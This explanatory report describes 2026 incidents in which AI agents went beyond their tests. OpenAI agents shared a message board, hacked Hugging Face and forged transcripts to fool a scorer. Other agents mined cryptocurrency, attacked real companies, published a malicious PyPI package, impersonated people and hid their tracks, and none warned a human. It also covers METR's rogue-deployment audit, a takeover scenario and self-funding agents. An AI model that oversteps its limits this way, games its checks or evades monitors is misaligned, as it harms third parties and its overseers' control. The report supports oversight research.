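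The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI provided an internal service that fetched packages for them. Because all the agents shared this service, they could see traces of one another's activity in it. The service could reach the internet, and an agent that found a flaw in it could use it to reach the internet too.

### The signs OpenAI missed

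Agents had been misusing the package service for two months. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the service, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file, wrote a note there asking other agents to upload the missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used the service to get online, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed.

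On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led staff to the run, where they saw agents using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and the subsequent investigation uncovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

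OpenAI's staff therefore had many of the relevant facts before the attack, but nobody with the authority to act had put them together.

### How isolated agents became a group

Agents were online again within a day. On the evening of 8 July, one of them decided that the flaw in its task could never reveal the flag, and posted a request for ideas in the package service, which became the agents' main message board. "We've found other agents!" another agent wrote in its chain of thought, the text that a model produces as it works through a problem. This text is the main evidence of what the agents "believed" or "wanted". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

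Agents seem to have turned to the board because they were given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking the software. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

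### How they divided the work

The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became a coordinator. It assigned agents to replace the test software with an easier version, tamper with transcripts, or interfere with the scoring program. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

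The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared tool, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which let readers check who had written a message. These rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply, and went ahead.

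Wijk and colleagues think the group did several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone, including learning about the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it normally can't observe what happens next. With the board, it could leave behind a small program to report to the others after it stopped. About a dozen agents sent suggestions or code to one volunteer, whose program revealed part of the command that started the scorer. The volunteer could not benefit from this, and a malfunction could have ruined its own result.

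Other experiments depended on similar sacrifices. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured reluctant ones. One agent tried to force its system to restart and never came back. The others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The agents also developed a way to forge transcripts so that they showed one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contain such forgeries. The forgeries they found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators note that subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

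### The attack

The board's founder had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another AI model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. Early on 11 July the same agent made a Hugging Face server disclose private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. Within the next 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

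More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack, most of them soon after they learned of it. Hundreds dropped other work to do so. A few agents directed the others, who specialised in different parts of the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also used systems belonging to customers of two other companies as staging posts.

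The attack slowed partly by chance. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Discovery and a second intrusion

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It did not name the attacker, as *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* points out. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

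On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI made this connection on 20 July, 12 days after the agents got online, and disclosed it publicly the next day.

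A separate intrusion had set off the alert. Agents had used a publicly known flaw to take over a machine underneath their isolated environment, then moved through connected systems. In another run that day, agents using a different unreleased model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's own security monitoring. One agent also solved its assigned task. Three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert, staff began shutting the test down.

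The first agents' work remained after they were stopped, and later agents could reuse it. If this can happen on a company's own supervised hardware, it would be even harder to prevent on a cluster that nobody inspects.

### Why the agents did it

At first, most people thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face said so, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues disagreed after using AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and that this was the main motive for around 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, corrected its earlier account in response.

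The difference is smaller than it looks, since records of past attempts might reveal both the answers and how the scorer worked. The investigators also had little time to check the classifications. But if the classifications are right, withholding the answers would not have prevented the attack, because the agents could already produce the flags.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and in many cases to help other agents pass it. To do this, they collected credentials, took control of computers, recruited allies and falsified records. A system that sought power for its own sake might do the same. Controlling more computers helps with many difficult goals, so an agent can become dangerous without aiming to dominate people. A developer that tests only for that aim could miss this danger.

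The agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. The main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's systems and the test. Another agent realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to. A malicious operator with the same access could have done much more harm.

Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular timestamp on a website with no function for doing so. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. The behaviour was therefore partly a learned response to being stuck, and impossible tasks gave it many opportunities to appear.

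### No agent warned a human

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Ethical objections seldom changed what agents did, but one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed the plan complied.

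Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to contact anyone but didn't look for one. A few raised concerns on the message board instead.

This is discouraging for any plan that relies on agents to report one another. Hundreds of agents witnessed the attack, and if even one had warned OpenAI on 10 July, staff might have prevented the worst of it. However, nobody seems to have told these agents how to report a problem, so it is unclear what they would have done if reporting had been easy.

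An OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board. The agents may also have taken their peers' behaviour as permission, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating. The investigators did not test either explanation.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This describes the immediate causes well, but "rare" is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own account, agents had left each other notes and reached the internet during unrelated training in May. Willison (2026) later drew attention to another incident in May that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Other companies also had incidents that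 summer.

OpenAI adds that the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that adding its usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests itself, once it knew what to look for. Even if the results hold up, they provide little reassurance about unsupervised agents, because their operators can leave such protections out.

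The two reports also seem to conflict over the forged transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but the investigators found forgeries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report states whether they do.

The harm is less disputed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers only to its own customers.

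### Limits of the outside investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from the last week. The agreement excluded the events of May, the intrusion of 19 July, OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. The public record on those subjects depends heavily on OpenAI's account.

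OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It withheld some details about the research model and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

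Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They warn that this may have made the attackers seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. They also cannot rule out that their AI assistants lied to them.

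METR has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, which can refuse to let it in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The main numbers are probably reliable, because they come from a large store of messages that the investigators could match to individual transcripts. Their findings about motives and the absence of deeper deception are less certain.

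### California's lawsuit

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the break-in. California opened its own investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested models without proper safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide full details.

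OpenAI replied that it had published two reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said in a statement that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, gives some support to both sides, writing that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

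OpenAI's timeline is the best evidence that this attack was foreseeable. Agents had already used the same service to communicate, get online and gain administrator access, and staff had found much of this before they restarted the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Whether its conduct was unlawful is for the court to decide.

California wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices. It also seeks repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but orders to end the practices could matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

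### How close was this to an AI takeover?

Cotra made the most disputed judgement about the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay published the same week as the investigators' report. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

She was comparing how far agents' behaviour had moved with how far it still had to go. She was not estimating the probability of a takeover or saying that these agents had nearly achieved one. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file, whereas this one involved more than a thousand agents that cooperated for days, made sacrifices for one another and tried to hide what they had done. She argued that after another jump of that size, agents could be motivated to try to maintain a hidden group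 of copies inside an AI company. She expected leading models to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents would then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could gain control of its operations and the development of later models. If governments and militaries also depended on those models by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

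Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were sceptical. One listed possible routes to a takeover, such as advanced nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup or a biological attack, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's forecast covered only the first step. A third wondered whether "rogue" was the right word for a system that was just trying very hard to finish its task. A fourth asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connection.

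Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also alarmed, and worries in *Import AI 471* that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people (Clark, 2026). The speed is hard to dispute, since hundreds of agents joined a complicated operation within hours. The evidence that they coordinate better is weaker, because they also impersonated one another by accident, overwrote each other's work and spread false theories about why their systems kept restarting.

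Cotra's "50%" is difficult to assess because nobody has defined the scale. Part of the jump in numbers came from OpenAI's decision to launch tens of thousands of agents at once with a shared service. A takeover would require agents to deceive people for months, whereas these agents concentrated on an automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from humans. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to be stealthy, but thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

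Her narrower claim, that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, is more plausible. These agents ran a message board for days without the company's leaders understanding what it was, and others found secret keys there a week later. If agents could do the same while trying to hide, some of the hardware that AI companies think they supervise would be unmonitored.

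## Other incidents and an audit of agents inside AI companies

Agents had reached outside systems without permission before the Hugging Face attack, and more such cases became public later in 2026. In one earlier case, an agent also used computing power without permission.

### ROME and the diverted chips

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and other multi-step tasks, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that ROME, without being asked, used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency during training and opened a connection to a computer outside their network.

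The first warning came early one morning, when an Alibaba Cloud firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The team at first suspected a wrong setting or an outside hacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which ROME was running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started the commands responsible.

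The developers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually describes something that helps achieve another goal, such as extra money or chips. But they also write that the tasks didn't require either action, and they don't explain how mining would have raised the agent's score. ROME may just have tried many commands during training, including some that nothing discouraged. The developers quote none of the agent's reasoning, so a news story that says ROME wanted money or freedom goes beyond the evidence. They also give no date, duration or number of chips, so readers can't judge how large the diversion was.

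ROME was not an especially strong agent, solving about a quarter of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. An agent already running on a machine with valuable chips apparently needs little skill to misuse them.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and found three incidents by the next day. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

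Irregular, the testing company that also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, had built all the tests involved. In each, the agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said the agent had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But a misconfiguration had left the agent online. Anthropic had switched off its usual protections against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

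The earliest case, from January 2026, involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic was still training. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. The agent then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four runs, it attacked the company despite recognising that the company was real. It downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account.

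An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. To open an account there, the agent tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a way to register without one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new software. One of the systems leaked login details, which the agent used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

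### Anthropic changes its mind about the cause

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite the possible harm.

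The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early on, the agent wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the information the agent had received, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly concluded that the system was real after only about 1% of its actions.

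Anthropic also replayed the point at which the agent was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the agent mentioned that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the agent went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

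Instructions also became less effective within a few steps. In replays, reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. The agent was already pursuing an attack in these replays, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary work. Still, an operator who gives an agent rules once and leaves it alone for a week is relying on those rules to remain effective for thousands of steps.

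Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than whether the target was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. This fell to 23% with a notice on the company's system prohibiting access, and to zero with a note from the operator.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. When researchers later asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might 27% of the time if told its answer was private and 13% of the time otherwise, which makes the finding on honesty slightly less reassuring.

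Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training, but it admitted one mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. It now thinks leaving out the exercises contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. This is a small example of how commercial pressure can weaken safety even at a company that cares about it.

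Later models did better in a simulated version of the hacking test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. The software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably much higher than in normal use. All these conclusions are Anthropic's own, but it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

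### Meta, Google and a British government test

On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a security test. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Fortune reported that Meta promised a full retrospective.

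Google's case became public in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models broke into three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular, but reportedly retrieved no information.

The same supplier was involved in all of these cases, so they are not independent evidence about how often developers make mistakes. They show that one supplier's error can affect several leading AI companies at once. They also make it harder to blame the break-ins on one company's training methods, although it isn't surprising that agents told to hack something did so.

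In another case the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July, using seven models, all with open internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's finding that Claude hid nothing doesn't cover this incident, which Anthropic was still planning to assess. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later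 agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to misleading instructions in some runs, which made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

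### How the cases compare

| Case | Who gave internet access | Computing power taken | What people told the agent to do | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Nobody intentionally | Yes, for mining | Unrelated tasks | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Nobody; agents exploited a flaw | Ran code on 41 outside servers | Hack test software | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2 days; 12 days |
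| Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic and Irregular, by mistake | None reported | Hack a fictional target | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Anthropic and Irregular, by mistake | None reported | Hack a fictional target | Anthropic | About 7 months |
| Meta | Irregular, by mistake | None reported | Take a security test | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Irregular, by mistake | None reported | Take a security test | Unclear | Public after about 4 months |
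| AISI | AISI, deliberately | None reported | Hack a simulated network | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days |

The speed of discovery depended heavily on whether there was live monitoring. AISI's staff found the problem within three days of the first unauthorised action, after an alert about unusual traffic, and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic had complete transcripts but did not look for break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to.

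ROME is the only one of these agents known to have diverted chips to its own purpose. The others mostly entered outside systems looking for a flag. None is known to have copied its own weights or established a lasting presence on other people's hardware.

### METR's audit of four companies

A misbehaving agent could find far more computing power in an AI company's own systems than in most of the places these agents reached. METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

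The audit covered February and March, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, collected records of past misbehaviour, and placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) organises the reasoning by means, motive and opportunity.

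The agents could obtain about as much computing power as the employees they worked for and set up other agents on it. When they could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. But they were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made no money in any of four runs.

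As at Hugging Face, the motive could simply be to finish a task. Companies often limit the computing power for each task, so an agent that takes more may be more likely to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 was once told to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit, so the agent went online and used somebody's free AI service instead. On one very hard programming task, the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

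Agents had the opportunity because employees doing ordinary work often let them use the employees' full permissions, which can include starting jobs on the company's cloud. At Anthropic, this could have given an agent enough hardware to run about one copy of a leading model. Obtaining the model weights would have been harder at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access.

METR concluded that agents at these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly" when it first states the conclusion, which makes it sound firmer than it is.

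The reassuring part of this conclusion holds only if somebody starts an investigation. The conclusion also describes models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. AISI's later Zero Energy results show progress on long tasks but not on hiding.

As part of the audit, METR compiled a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 so far and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. Twenty-five involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to produce the detailed scores, although seven of the incidents involved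 that model.

### What incident reports leave out

Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests and two from companies that reported them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. These counts depend on how much each company discloses, and Anthropic publishes long reports on its models' faults. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

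Companies also choose when to disclose incidents and how much to say about them. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google kept its case quiet for months, until The Wall Street Journal reported it. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. In response to the Meta case, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

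Cases that nobody detected are missing. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. It found no agent that had effectively erased the evidence, but this is partly because such an agent would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

No one can calculate a general rate of misbehaviour from these reports. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure was ten in 122, or about one in 12. The difference probably reflects how many agents were actually online and how hard their tasks were, as well as how the agents behaved.

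Some of the bias may exaggerate the danger. Most of the break-ins happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But METR believes most of its 24 publicly reported incidents occurred during real use, so misbehaviour in general also happens outside tests.

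## Agents and attackers that operate without supervision today

Every agent in those incidents belonged to an organisation that could switch it off. Some developers deliberately release agents that run without supervision and pay for their own computers. Criminals also use agents, and have good reason to keep anyone else from monitoring those agents.

### How Automaton works

The best-known self-funding agent is Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released as open-source software in February 2026. Conway Research's own description of the project, *Automaton*, presents it as the first AI able to support, copy and improve itself with no person involved.

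A person installs the software, names the agent and writes its first instruction. The software then creates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to open an account with Conway Cloud, Wen's hosting service. There the agent can rent servers, register web addresses and use models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against an ordinary currency. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that Conway Cloud requires no proof of identity, but that nobody had yet verified whether it could supply computing power at a meaningful scale.

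From then on the agent repeats a cycle in which a model reads the agent's balance and history, chooses an action and receives the result. When money runs low, the software switches to a cheaper model and slows down. The agent stops when its balance reaches zero. An agent with money to spare can start a new agent by renting another server, funding a new wallet and writing the new agent's first instruction.

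The new agent gets a copy of the software but no model weights, so this falls short of the self-replication in Palisade's experiments. Both agents still rent their models, and the supplier could cut off their access. An automaton can also rewrite its own code, except for a short "constitution" that forbids harming people, sending spam and deceiving anyone. These rules offer weak protection because the software is open source and an operator can delete them before starting it. Operators can add money to the wallet at any time, so an automaton that has run for months hasn't necessarily earned anything.

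### How many such agents cover their costs

According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were running. He was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. This suggests strong demand, but also means Wen was paying for some of the computing power. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked and expected most of the agents to fail.

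Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch. But registrations are a poor measure of activity. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid* counts about 589,000 agents registered under the standard that Automaton uses, but only about $1 million in total payments between agents. Speculators briefly pushed the value of a token named after the project above $11 million, but they were betting on the idea, not paying for the agents' work.

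No one, including Wen, seems to have published how many automatons cover their costs, but figures from similar projects suggest that few would. One platform shuts agents down when their deposits run out, and build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists their accounts. One agent that tracks transfers between blockchains had spent $6.96 in 37 days. Its paid service had received 32 calls at one cent each, which would cover less than 5% of that. The platform says that many of its agents earn money, but an agent can do so without covering its costs.

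The wider market is also small. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* (2026) found measured use of 96,056 services for AI agents. At list prices, 30 days of that use was worth $74,931, an average of 78 cents per service. Even a lightly active agent on build or die typically costs $3 to $15 a month. Many of the services are probably ordinary software that doesn't have to cover its own costs, and a few may earn far more than the average.

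Agents on another platform, iLands, look for human customers. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, said in September that more than 27,000 agents were each using about 23 cents' worth of computing power a day, much of it at the company's expense (reproduced in Smith, 2026). Only 173 had run out of credit, but new agents start with $3 to $10, enough for about 13 to 43 days at that rate, so many may not have had time to run out.

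By 23 October, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026) counted 77,508 active agents. The outside earnings it advertised were mostly single jobs or sales worth between $20 and $105. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026), a podcast host described a smaller job. If all $8 went towards the agent's credit, it would pay for about five weeks at the average rate. An iLands agent therefore needs very little income to keep running, at least at subsidised prices, but many seem to find no customers. *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) quotes emails from agents reporting weeks without a sale, including one that had made nothing in 78 days. The emails are a skewed sample, since agents with plenty of customers have less reason to write to journalists, and an agent's account of its own finances may be wrong.

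A few AI agents have made money. The BBC called Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, a "crypto millionaire". But most of these agents have depended on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so their income lasts only while people want to speculate on them.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a simulation of file-sharing servers that follow fixed financial rules and don't use an AI model. Every 12 hours, each server decides whether to renew its lease, start another server or pass on its remaining money before it expires. With €10,000 and no income, the system grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With income supplied by the researchers, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days by replacing those that expired. The simulated system could therefore rent and copy servers automatically,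 but it needed outside income to keep running.

The researchers also let each new server inherit a slightly different level of caution about spending. Less cautious servers multiplied faster when money was plentiful. The researchers expected cautious servers to survive better when income paused, but found no such advantage. If the same happened among AI agents, those that take the most risks might become the most common.

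### Stages of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a framework for judging how independent such a system really is. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources to keep itself running, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
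|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, money and computers that a person supplies | Ending the program or withdrawing its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds money and covers its own costs | Shutting down its server or account |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new servers and continues there | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its methods and code as conditions change | The same, while the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

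An agent reaches level 2 when, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ models + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Automaton has features from all four levels, including copying and self-modification. But an automaton that depends on its owner's money has not passed level 1. Copies that all run on Conway Cloud also don't meet the purpose of level 3, because one company could shut them all down.

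### Technical, economic and legal barriers

Reliability over long periods is the main technical barrier. An agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small mistake in the first week can spoil everything that follows. Changes to its own code or instructions can also break things that used to work. In an earlier version of their paper, Qu and colleagues add that outsiders can trick an agent into sending them money, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads.

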